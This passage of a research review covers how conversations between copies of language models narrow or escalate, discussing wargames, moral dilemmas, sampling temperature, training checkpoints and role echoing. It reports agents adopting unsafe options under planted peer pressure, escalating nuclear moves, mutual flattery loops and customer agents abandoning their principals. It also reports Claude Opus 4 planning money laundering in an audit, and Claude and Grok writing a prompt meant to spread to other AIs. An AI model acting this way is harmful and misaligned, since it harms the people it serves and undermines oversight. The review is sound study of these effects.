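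Some evidence suggests that the examples matter, because models that were given only a user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies. But the examples might just produce a fixed level of rudeness. Nudo and colleagues also collected only single replies, so toxicity had no chance to compound over several turns. In a longer conversation, the same 30 posts would stay in the prompt and might keep the persona stable. Compounding would be more likely if the agent's own replies replaced the original examples.

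### Deliberation and drastic choices

The most direct comparison of a group of copies with a single instance concerns moral dilemmas. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models each rated alone, on a scale from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit others. Two or three copies of each model then discussed the same dilemma for up to six rounds, instructed to work toward a shared judgment, and each copy gave a final rating in private.

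Groups accepted harm more readily than single instances did in personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people. The estimated effect was 0.594 in log-odds, meaning that being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a single instance had a 30% chance of giving a rating of 5 or more, a copy in a group would have about a 44% chance. Groups and single instances did not differ significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many.

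The size of the effect varied between models. The odds rose about fivefold for Gemma 3 and more than threefold for Qwen3, but GPT-4.1 changed significantly only in groups of three. Since all the speakers in a group were copies of one model, differences in their values can't explain the shift. Human groups also become more willing to accept harm in such dilemmas, so the shift isn't unique to language models. Whether it counts as a move to an extreme depends on the moral theory used, since some theories hold that saving the larger number is right.

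A larger effect appeared in a business task. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini would keep investing in a failing division because it had invested there before, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. An instance working alone favored the other division, giving the failing one an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million. When two instances discussed the decision as equals for three rounds, they escalated in 99.2% of trials. When one had the final say and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2%.

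The size of this reversal is unclear because the solo result is an amount of money and the pair results are rates. The result for equals is also hard to reconcile with another of the study's tests, in which the model advised an executive who wanted to put more money into the failing division. The model supported that plan in none of 500 trials. Something about deciding jointly seems to have changed the outcome, but the rates don't show what it was.

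Other groups of agents don't become more extreme. Psychologists call it group polarization when discussion moves people further in the direction they already favored. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) found almost none of it in simulated discussions. The average shift over 24 configurations was −0.09 scale points, with a standard deviation of 0.56, so it can't be distinguished from zero. One wording of the agents' profiles produced a shift of −0.44, another sign that prompts can matter more than discussion.

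Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that agents' positions converged during discussion, while as many as 72% of the important facts dropped out. The final positions remained close to the base model's prior, much as the chains of Bayesian learners return to what the learners expected at the start. On this account, deliberation narrows the range of views and produces an extreme result only if the model's prior is extreme.

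Pressure from other agents can quickly produce extreme results. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026), agents debating safety decisions never adopted the unsafe option under neutral conditions, even after three rounds. When a planted majority favored that option, they adopted it in 91% of cases after one round and 90% after two. The rate fell to 23% after three rounds, but 76% of the answers in that round were unreadable. If those were counted as not adopting the unsafe option, almost all the readable answers did adopt it. Most of the effect was present after one round, so it came mainly from the planted opinions rather than from repeated exchange.

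The same paper found that a planted majority had a larger effect with five agents than with three. Copies without planted opinions may also behave differently in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that bias in a group can change in strength and even in kind as the group grows. Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs and groups of three, but that result doesn't show how thirty copies would behave.

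### What remains when one instance faces the scenario alone

The table compares each rise with what a single instance does, or with the closest available substitute.

| Experiment | Copies of one model? | Comparison without the exchange | What remains of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight countries | Yes | None | Unknown |
| Nuclear crises | In 3 of 21 games | First turn only | Unknown |
| Hostile thread | Yes | Same thread with a constructive first reply | A clear increase, which then fades |
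| Imitated users | No exchange | Every reply is a single reply | No rise from exchange to measure |
| Personal moral dilemmas | Yes | One instance rates alone | Odds of a higher rating about 1.8 times as large |
| Failing investment | Yes | One instance decides alone | Large for equals, but the measures differ |

In the wargames, both sides choose their opening moves before seeing anything from each other, so those moves serve as a partial control. The Gemini copies took their first nuclear step on turn 1, so the exchange can't have caused it. Claude, on its first turn against its own copy, already called this its "decisive moment" and cited the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again. The exchange may still have affected what happened later in these games.

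Models also differ widely when they answer single questions. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which seven models chose from fixed responses to 400 international scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B chose escalation far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Llama played all the countries in a wargame, a high escalation score would partly reflect a preference it had before the game began.

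The investment study shows that a scenario can also make o4-mini persist with a failing investment when it has no partner. In one version, a single instance played an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. It gave that division 69% of the money on average.

The moral dilemmas are therefore the cleanest remaining evidence that an exchange between copies has an effect of its own, but the groups had up to six rounds to think while the single instance had one. In Kong and colleagues' long conversations, a single instance rereading its own text drifted about as far from its opening as three copies did. A fairer control for the dilemmas would have one instance reconsider its own answer six times. If its ratings rose as much as the group's, the cause would be the extra rounds rather than the other copies.

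## How temperature, training and internal mechanisms affect the direction

Whether an exchange between copies of a model turns bland or extreme depends partly on how randomly the model picks words, how its developers trained it, and how it processes the text it has already written. The most useful experiments changed one of these factors and kept the rest the same. Nearly all of them measured variety, so they are better evidence about why conversations narrow than about why some become intense.

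### Temperature

Kong and colleagues found that raising the temperature expanded the vocabulary of two models but kept their conversations closer to the opening. They tested four models at five temperatures from 0 to 2, running three 200-round conversations at each setting. From the lowest temperature to the highest, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold and GPT-4-mini's about 21-fold. Over the same range, Phi-4's average distance from its opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and GPT-4-mini's fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

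The results at temperatures in between follow no simple rule. The table shows how much farther from its opening (+) or closer to it (−) each model stayed than at the standard temperature of 0.9.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.022 | +0.046 | +0.062 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.004 | +0.042 | −0.008 | −0.089 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.027 | −0.046 | −0.058 | −0.047 |
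| Phi-4 | −0.022 | −0.074 | −0.080 | −0.145 |

DeepSeek-V3 moved farthest at a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4-mini at 0.5, and Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.9. Kong and colleagues describe the pattern as roughly an inverted U, but the last two don't fit that shape, because they moved less at 0.5 than at 0. Only Phi-4's fall at 2.0 is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

That fall probably comes from gibberish. At a temperature of 2.0, Phi-4 was already writing strings of unrelated word fragments in round 2, so the first ten rounds, which serve as the reference point, were gibberish too. The measure therefore compares averages of random fragments, which look alike. Separate Phi-4 runs were also only 0.02 apart at this temperature, though they are very unlikely to have settled on the same subject. Kong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a general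 effect of temperature.

At temperature 0 there is no random sampling, so separate runs should be nearly identical, but Phi-4's were 0.45 apart. The script gives the instances new names and ID numbers in every run, and this small difference seems to have sent the conversations in different directions.

Kong and colleagues also tried a sampler that avoids recent content. For each token, it considers the 5 to 15 most likely candidates and penalizes those that would bring the message closer in meaning to recent messages. With Llama 3 8B, the average distance from the opening was 0.110 with this sampler and 0.144 without it. The sampler always picks the candidate with the best score, so it also removes randomness, which may explain part of the drop.

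Research on repetition loops helps explain why temperature is such a blunt tool. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, studied loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small base models, as they continued a text alone. To leave a loop, the model has to pick a different token from the one that continues it. Let Δ be the gap between the model's raw scores for the repeating token and for its best rival. The chance of leaving at any one step is then roughly

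exp(−Δ/T).

With a gap of 7, the chance that a sampled token breaks the loop is about 1 in 1,100 at temperature 1, about 1 in 106 at 1.5, and less than one in a million at 0.5. The gap grows as the loop repeats and then levels off, so a loop is easiest to leave early.

A longer text offers more chances to escape a loop. Over N tokens, escape becomes likely at a temperature of about Δ/ln N, where Δ is the gap. For a gap of 7, that temperature is about 1.5 over 100 tokens and 0.76 over 10,000. Two instances that exchange single emoji write only a few dozen tokens in 30 turns, so they get few chances to leave the loop, and it may look more permanent than it would in a longer run.

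Farid found that coherent text appeared only in a narrow band of temperatures between repetition and gibberish, and that some prompts had no such band. Larger models needed higher temperatures to leave the same kind of loop. Farid also tried raising the temperature only once a loop began, deleting the text back to where the loop started, and adjusting the temperature continuously. All three methods removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the loop being stored in the context, while these methods act on the sampling. But deleting the loop does remove it from the context, and that did no better, so the text leading up to a loop may be enough to restart it.

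Similar traps exist in models that fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. Such a model can produce a chain of sentences by repeatedly filling in one blanked-out word. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026), such chains stayed stuck for thousands of steps at moderate to low temperatures.

There is much less evidence about intensity, apart from the wargames in which Elbaum and Panter reduced escalation by lowering the temperature. DeepSeek-V3's published sample at temperature 2.0 is half readable and quite feverish, with phrases such as "resonance-rapture". One excerpt can't show that a higher temperature makes conversations more intense, but scoring the readable messages at each temperature would be an easy way to test this.

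### Training stages

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish make this point about Anthropic's models, which differ in their training text, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it. The changes between Claude generations therefore can't show which part of training produced or removed the bliss ending.

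OLMo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because the Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints, saved versions of the model from different points in its training. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better (preference training), and finally writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones (reinforcement learning). Copies of each checkpoint talked to each other for 30 turns, starting from the same five open prompts.

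| Stage | Checkpoint | How the conversations went |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Step 1,000 | Offers of help with long chains of postscripts, repeated exactly |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Step 6,000 | Word-for-word loops in all five |
| Preference training | Final | Coding tutorials, a fantasy story that keeps advancing, no typical ending |
| Reinforcement learning | Steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing, glowing squid |
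| Reinforcement learning | Step 2,300 | Short meditative phrases and leaf emoji in four of five |

The fine-tuned checkpoints produced mild conversations with little variety. Preference training restored variety, and late reinforcement learning reduced it again, but with a "zen" tone in messages such as "(Just being. Together.)". With the script and prompts unchanged, the same model family moved from bland repetition to something close to the quiet form of bliss.

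With only five conversations per checkpoint, these results are suggestive at best. Four meditative endings out of five are consistent with any true rate from about 28% to 99%. Although one of the released model's conversations finished with "Yes. I'm here. Always.", the model had no typical ending, so the drift toward minimalism is less certain than it appears from the row for step 2,300.

Training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers before any conversation starts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had small versions of OLMo 3 answer each prompt 16 times and calculated the average embedding distance between the answers. They compared three ways of training the same base model. Think learns to reason step by step before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips the first two stages. The numbers are percentages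 of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

In both tests, fine-tuning appeared to reduce variety the most, but the results for preference training differed. Preference training made the Instruct model's separate answers more alike, yet it ended the loops in conversation. These results are compatible because a model can open every story the same way and still avoid repeating itself within each one. The preference data for Instruct also included multi-turn conversations, which may have taught the model to add something new in each reply.

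Karouzos and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the training data. The examples used to fine-tune Think came from only two other models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the lost variety. Another company's model could therefore lose its variety at a different stage from OLMo, or lose less of it.

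In creative writing, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Kong and colleagues found the same split in long conversations, where vocabulary grew as the range of topics shrank. Karouzos and colleagues found it in separate answers to a single prompt, so it can occur without an exchange.

Reducing a model's refusals did not prevent narrowing either. Kong and colleagues ran the usual three-instance conversations with Cydonia 24B and Noromaid 20B, two community fine-tunes for role play with weaker safety limits. The distance these conversations moved from their opening did not differ significantly from that of the standard models. The comparison is loose because the standard models are not the ones the fine-tunes were built from. The fine-tunes are also still chat models, so the result doesn't show what a model without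 post-training would do. Kong and colleagues did not measure hostility or explicit content, where fewer refusals would be most likely to matter.

They also tried training a model directly for variety. At each turn, Qwen 7B wrote six candidate messages, and reinforcement learning rewarded those farthest in meaning from recent messages and from the opening. Distance from the opening rose by 0.40, but nearly all of the rise came at the start. The rise was 0.09 when measured from the second ten rounds instead of the first ten, and it was not statistically significant. The transcripts had turned into nonsense, and one mostly repeated "next step" in English and Chinese.

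The embedding distance between these runs rose because each one repeated different nonsense. It fell in the temperature test, where the nonsense was equally random in every run. Embedding distance is a poor guide to variety once the text stops making sense. The reward made this problem worse, because gibberish is an easy way to get far from a normal conversation.

### Rare words, copying and the Assistant Axis

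A model that rereads its own text may gradually stop using its rarer words. Few of the rare words from early in Kong and colleagues' 200-round runs appeared in the last ten rounds, but when each word last appeared is more informative than that count. If the rare words had each kept appearing steadily in one ten-round stretch out of four, more than half of them would have appeared in the last three of the 20 stretches. In the actual runs, half of the rare words did not appear again after about the ninth stretch.

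Some of these words may really have dropped out. But a word that appears once in the first 40 rounds may normally occur much less often than once every 40 rounds, and many such words would disappear early from any text. Shuffling the order of the rounds and repeating the count would show how much of the loss is real.

Copying is a more specific mechanism. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns that have occurred before. Suppose the transcript contains "Different gym, different scale" and a new message has reached "Different gym, different". An induction head locates the word that followed the earlier "different" and makes that word, "scale", more probable. Every repetition adds another example to copy, which could be why the gap in Farid's loops grows.

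Kong and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3 8B. They first identified its induction heads using repeated random strings, whose second half can be predicted only by copying. Then they fed the model transcripts of the conversations and examined 759 places where a word had usually had the same successor. The four strongest heads gave 0.214 of their attention to the usual successor and 0.129 to other words that had followed in the same position. The model's raw score for the usual successor was higher by 3.92 on average, which makes it about 50 times as probable. The usual successor was the model's top prediction in 61% of cases.

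This shows that copying heads are active in such conversations, but not that they cause the narrowing. The word that usually follows another is often the most likely next word anyway, as "you" is after "thank", so the score could arise without copying. The heads' preference for these usual successors grew only slightly over the conversation (p = 0.038). To test causation, researchers could switch the heads off and check whether the conversation still narrows.

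The third mechanism affects the model's character rather than its wording. *The Assistant Axis* links the drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations to a direction in a model's internal activity that has the default assistant at one end. Certain prompts can also push a model away from that end. A different model played the user in these conversations (GPT-5 talking to Qwen3 32B, for example), so a model can drift this way without talking to a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

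If drift along this axis causes the bliss endings, two copies should move away from the assistant end before their language turns spiritual, and pushing their internal activity back toward that end should prevent the bliss. Unlike most tests of variety, this experiment would show what the conversation turns into as well as whether it narrows.

### Sycophancy

If copies lose variety because they keep agreeing with each other, making them less agreeable should restore it. Kong and colleagues tested this by changing Llama 3 8B's internal activity as it wrote. Using 2,000 questions in which a user states an opinion, they computed the average difference in activity between answers that match the opinion and answers that don't. They then shifted the model's activity in the opposite direction, away from agreement.

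On 300 other questions, this reduced the model's preference for the matching answer by 58%, from about 4.6 times as probable as the alternative to about 1.9 times. The model even became contrary, beginning its answer with "No" when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. But conversations between its copies narrowed as before.

This counts against sycophancy as the main cause of narrowing, though not decisively. The test had three runs per condition. Average distance from the opening rose by 0.022, but the margin of error includes a rise of up to about 0.07, or half of this model's usual 0.144. Kong and colleagues' single-instance runs are stronger evidence because they levelled off in the same way without a partner.

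Sycophancy remains a plausible cause of rising warmth. An instance that answers praise with slightly more praise has a gain above 1. Bowman and Fish explain the bliss conversations in a similar way. Kong and colleagues did not score the steered conversations for warmth, so their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### A return to the base model

Post-training hardly covers conversations without a user, so two copies may fall back on the base model's habits. If they do, they should sound less and less like an assistant. Some evidence fits this, such as the drift along the Assistant Axis and the Opus 4.5 instance that claimed to have been the human all along. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated the world as good, safe and alive about as highly as people do, while the post-trained version gave lower ratings. A conversation that grows more positive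 could therefore be moving back toward the base model's outlook.

The OLMo loops are evidence against this explanation. At the fine-tuning stage, the copies kept repeating offers of help and statements such as "As an AI, I don't have personal desires". A base model would be unlikely to write such exaggerated assistant language. GPT-5.2's endless action plans also look like products of post-training. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the base model was the most varied version, so a return to it should make the copies' writing more varied, at least at first. The missing experiment is a conversation between two copies of OLMo's base model, with the same script and prompts.

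### An assistant with no fixed character

"The Void", an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, proposes that the assistant is a character that a language model plays, and that post-training never properly defines it. On this view, developers specify some of the assistant's manners but not who it is, and the model fills the gap with patterns from its training text, including what people have written about AI. A user normally supplies a purpose, but two copies talking to each other have no user, so they have to improvise.

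This explanation predicts that endings vary between models and change with training, as they do. It may also explain why copies without a task so often discuss what they are. But GPT-5.2 kept producing procedures even when a prompt banned them, which looks more like a rigid character than an empty one. The explanation also can't account for repetition in general, because GPT-2 and Pythia fall into loops without having an assistant character. Its biggest weakness is that it could fit almost any ending, from silence to an invented lawsuit, so it doesn't predict whether exchanges turn bland or extreme.

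### Self-conditioning

In self-conditioning, a model's own earlier text makes similar text more likely. This predicts that outputs will narrow with or without a partner, and before or after post-training. Results from single instances and small base models are consistent with this prediction. Kong and colleagues prefer this explanation.

One of Kong and colleagues' own tests doesn't fit the self-conditioning explanation well. If rereading old messages causes narrowing, an instance that can't retrieve them should stay more varied. But when they removed the memory from GPT-4-mini's conversations, both distance from the opening and distance between runs fell, probably because each message without a history is another response to the same fixed prompt. GPT-4-mini's range was already small before any feedback, much as post-trained OLMo's separate answers were already alike. Self-conditioning explains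 why copies get stuck better than it explains why they stay in a small region to begin with.

Copying also doesn't determine what the models get stuck on. It can preserve a farewell, a slogan or a line about climbing grades equally well, so the content has to come from training and the prompt. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests one reason conversations might turn mystical: the model may favor claims that are harder to contradict in each reply, and few claims are harder to contradict than "everything is one". The post also considers whether models simply prefer bliss. A reader objects that Claude shows stronger preferences for practical work, such as designing a cheap water filter, so a conversation that followed its preferences should end up on that kind of work.

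Copying may also explain why the bliss conversations wind down into silence. An interviewer in *Claude Finds God* pointed out that they should become more and more manic if each instance exaggerates the other's message. Bowman and Fish agree that the conversations pass through distinct phases but don't claim to know why. Exaggeration might have the stronger effect while the messages are long and varied, and copying might have the stronger effect once they become short and alike. If so, a sampler that blocked exact repetition during the manic phase would keep the conversation intense for longer.

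## How roles, tasks, partners and a way to stop affect the direction

Besides temperature and training, the set-up can affect how a conversation between copies develops. An experimenter can give the copies opposing roles or a task, replace one copy with a different model, or let them end the conversation. Most of these changes seem to delay a model's usual ending or change its subject, but they rarely prevent it. Letting the copies stop may be an exception.

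### Opposing roles

Ko and Geiping ran the largest test of roles, using debates on 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. In one version, one copy was a supporter and the other an opposer. In another, both copies had the same neutral role. The number of models is given as seven in the paper's abstract and ten in its methods section, while the main results on where debates end cover eight.

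The researchers turned each message into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. This makes a debate about zoos comparable with one about taxes. A debate's endpoint is the embedding of its last message. To test whether each model has its own region of endpoints, they used a basin separation score:

score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints / spread of the model's own endpoints

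The spread is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their center. Suppose each endpoint were a single number and model A's debates ended at 0 and 2. Their center and spread would both be 1. If model B's debates ended at 4 and 6, the squared distances between A's endpoints and B's would be 16, 36, 4 and 16. Their average is 18, so A's score would be 18.

The eight models scored between 1.50 (Nemotron) and 4.08 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Ko and Geiping read any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but that threshold is too low. If B's debates ended at 0 and 2, as A's do, the squared distances would be 0, 4, 4 and 0, and A would score 2 even though the two models end in the same places. The score can't fall below 1, because the distance in the numerator always includes A's own spread.

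A better test is to subtract both models' published spreads from the average squared distance between their endpoints, which leaves the squared distance between their centers. Between each of the eight models and the model nearest to it, this squared distance is about 0.08 to 0.41, at least five times what chance would produce with 20 topics. So the models end in different places on average, but their endpoints also vary widely by topic. Grok 4.1's endpoints differ more from topic to topic than its center differs from that of the nearest model.

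Debates also separated by model when the copies had a neutral role, so the opposing roles didn't create the differences between models. Repeated runs of some of the debates with opposing roles ended in similar regions. The paper gives no separation or tone scores for the neutral version, so the roles may still have changed how strongly the models separated or how heated the endings were.

The roles also didn't keep the copies arguing. One copy was supposed to oppose the other, but Nemotron's agreement averaged 0.837 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was already about 0.8 in the first three turns. Grok 4.1 agreed least, at 0.123, but even its copies moved from slight disagreement to moderate agreement by the end. Assertiveness fell over the debate for five of the six models with published scores and rose only for Nemotron.

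Nemotron also had the highest intensity, at 0.843. This number probably measures force rather than feeling, since the paper introduces it as an example of high force. Nemotron's copies agreed with each other more and more firmly, and a search for hostility would miss that kind of intensity.

After every turn, the copies also rated statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the neutral role, each model settled at its own level. Grok leaned toward support and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint, but the copies did not reliably push each other to the ends of the scale. When different models debated in opposing roles, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral whichever side they argued. Some GPT debaters in the opposing role became supporters, but Grok stayed strongly supportive.

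### Confidence, rank and personas

Opposing roles can still make copies more extreme in their confidence that they will win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models, most of them now outdated, debate their own copies over three rounds. After each speech, each copy privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Each copy was told that its opponent was equally capable, so a sensible bet would be about 50. The average bet rose from 64.1 after the opening speeches to 75.2 after the closing ones. In 35% of the debates, both copies' final bets were above 75.

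Telling the copies that their chance of winning was exactly 50% limited the rise in their bets. The bets still rose from 50.0 to 57.1, but most of that increase came between the first two speeches, and no debate ended with both copies betting above 75.

Debating a copy doesn't seem to have caused the rise in confidence, which was about as large when different models debated (10.3 points) as when copies did (11.1 points). Having an opponent may not matter either. A model might also become more confident after writing three speeches for one side with nobody answering, but the experiment didn't test this.

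The format probably explains why these copies kept arguing while those in the other study stopped. Prasad and Nguyen required every rebuttal to quote and answer one of the opponent's claims, and they gave the copies strict judging criteria. Ko and Geiping asked for thoughtful contributions to an online forum. Copies seem to keep an opposing role longer when the task makes them act on it in every message.

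Rank can affect variety too. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that played early-career researchers and worked as equals produced the most varied ideas. Interdisciplinary teams of experts produced the least varied ones, and groups under a senior leader did only slightly better. The loss came from combining expertise with hierarchy rather than from seniority alone, since among equals the senior personas produced more varied ideas than the junior ones. The quality of the ideas differed only modestly.

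Other changes had less effect. Kong and colleagues gave their three copies distinct personas, longer backgrounds, history as a topic, a structured way to coordinate, or a direct instruction to be diverse. None of these significantly increased how far conversations moved from their opening or how much separate runs differed. The tests were small, but a simple request for variety isn't a strong remedy.

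### A different model as partner

If each model has its own usual ending, a conversation between two models might end at one of them, somewhere in between, or somewhere new. Ko and Geiping compared the distance between two models' endpoints when they debated each other with the distance when each debated its own copy:

contraction = 1 − distance when paired / distance when each debates its copy

If two models' endpoints are 10 apart when each model talks to a copy of itself and 8 apart when they talk to each other, the contraction is 20%. Across 17 pairings, contraction averaged 23.6% and ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3%, or almost no change, for Grok 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Partners usually became more alike but kept most of their differences.

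The researchers also measured how far each model was pulled toward its partner. A pull of 0 means that the model ended where it does with its own copy, and a pull of 1 means that it ended where its partner usually does. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.665, though GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner.

A pull above 0 doesn't prove that the partner had any influence, because endings vary by chance from run to run. If a model's debate with its copy happened to end unusually far from the partner's region, the next debate would probably end closer to it, whoever the partner was. Models with less consistent endings will therefore look more easily influenced than they are. The researchers could correct for this by repeating each debate between copies and measuring the pull between the two runs. Contraction has less of this problem, since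 chance affects both of the distances it compares.

The judge's tone scores are separate evidence that partners matter. This table shows the average change in a model's partners, compared with how they behave with their own copies. Agreement is scored from −1 to 1 and everything else from 0 to 1.

| Partner | Assertiveness | Agreement | Flattery | Comments on the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
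| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.1 | +0.11 | −0.28 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Nemotron | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.06 | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.00 |

Changing a model's partner can make an exchange more or less intense. Models became more assertive when they debated Nemotron or Grok and less assertive when they debated Haiku. Nemotron also made its partners more agreeable, while Grok made its partners much less agreeable.

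In a debate about banning cell phones in schools, Haiku asked whether it and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had tested their consensus or only reinforced it. The question was sensible, but Gemini praised the insight and began analyzing the conversation too, and the debate moved further from phones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, they answered each other's compliments with more compliments until their messages contained little else.

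Conversations between two different models rarely seem to end anywhere completely new. Their endpoints lay off the straight line between the two models' usual endings by an average of 0.82 times the distance between those endings, but ordinary differences between topics alone would put them off the line by 0.75 times that distance.

A free conversation between a Claude Sonnet model and Grok shows how two models' habits can blend. They invented a color called "synchroil", which stood for two AIs recognizing each other, wrote a covenant to honor it and performed a rite. They also composed a prompt meant to pass the idea on to any other AI that read it. Eventually Sonnet warned that they were repeating their own output and suggested ending, which Grok accepted in the same mystical style. The conversation had been inventive and intense for a long time, but it narrowed until the two were sending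 identical lines of symbols back and forth.

Adding speakers hasn't prevented narrowing either. Kong and colleagues found no significant gain in variety from combining models of different families in one group or from increasing the number of copies to five or ten.

### When one copy plays the user

When one copy of Grok played a user, the conversation covered more subjects than two assistants usually do, but with Grok's usual intensity. Assistants learn to talk to users, so this role might keep a conversation normal, and at first the "user" was bored at work and wanted help with pivot tables in Excel. Several turns later, both copies were writing in capitals about fantasy football, a boss fight in the video game *Elden Ring*, craft beer and synthwave music.

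When one copy of a Claude model played the user, the copies kept saying goodbye in new ways. They exchanged hearts and a hug, and the copy playing the user finally described closing the laptop. The role added a small story to the farewell but didn't prevent it. These are only two individual transcripts, but in both the model kept its usual manner when its role changed.

Luo and Laban suggest that a model trained as an assistant tends to fall back into assistant behavior when it plays the client, and that its partner's replies add more examples of that behavior to the transcript. Both models reread the transcript before replying, so each slip makes the next more likely, and eventually the two may sound the same.

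Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, measured how often agents in sales conversations drop their role and begin to speak for the other side. One agent was a customer and the other sold cars, hotel rooms or industrial supplies, and each had private goals. The researchers tested 22 versions of customer models with three sellers in more than 2,500 conversations, and also varied the prompt. GPT-4o judged whether either agent had dropped its role.

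| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 to 73%, depending on the task |
| GPT-4o | 58% in car sales, 25% in hotel booking, 17% in supplies |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 to 13%, depending on the task |
| GPT-5 | 2 to 10%, depending on the task |

Customers dropped their role more often than sellers, as the explanation from training predicts. One customer, after booking a room, told the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" A buyer of battery cells sent the supplier a sales proposal with its own price and delivery date. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Because 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed deal, checking only for completed deals would not reveal the problem.

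Reasoning reduced the echoing rate only slightly, from 37.7% without it to about 33% at low, medium and high effort. A prompt that told the customer to represent only its own interests reduced echoing in some models but didn't eliminate it. Making each agent state its role in every message brought the rate down to 9%, but part of that drop may come from leaving out the Gemini models, which include the worst performer.

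Echoing was less common overall in doctor-patient conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority keeps the roles apart. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with an echoing rate of 30%, well above its average in sales.

The measured rate of echoing depends on which model is used to label the conversations. On the same sample, GPT-4o labeled 28% of conversations as containing echoing, and GPT-4.1 labeled 46%. Large differences between the tested models are safer to rely on than the exact rates, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human reviewers in 91% of the cases the reviewers checked.

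Most of the pairings combined two different models, and the paper doesn't report results for pairs of copies separately, so it can't show whether copies echo each other more than different models do. Echoing reduces variety in the sense that the two speakers become more alike, but the study didn't measure variety or intensity.

### Tasks, topics and banned habits

A task gives copies something to discuss besides themselves. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) studied 12 pairs, some of them copies of one model, in which a designer and a programmer had to develop a game based on Fibonacci numbers. The task limited the variety of the conversations, which all kept returning to variations of the assignment, although the range of topics still differed sharply between pairs. Two copies of Qwen3 and two of Llama 3.2 used much of the same wording without simply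 repeating each other, while communication in some other pairs broke down completely.

Giving a model a very different task doesn't always prevent a conversation from reaching the model's usual ending. Anthropic ran automated audits in which Claude Opus 4 had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions reached the spiritual bliss state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor tried to elicit dangerous behavior, and the model began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering. The model ended with the Japanese words for "one", "nothing" and "emptiness" and a reference to the Buddha.

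The 13% is much lower than the rate in free conversations between copies, most of which had reached spiritual themes by turn 30. The task probably accounts for much of the difference, but the model was also talking to an auditor with a goal instead of a copy with an open-ended prompt. The model can therefore reach bliss with a task and a different partner, though less often than two copies with nothing to do.

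In experiments with GPT-5.2, neither a topic nor a ban on frameworks was enough on its own. A conversation about climbing with no ban ended in a loop, and a pair with the ban but no topic ended up with a set of rules for writing a rough paragraph and walking away from it.

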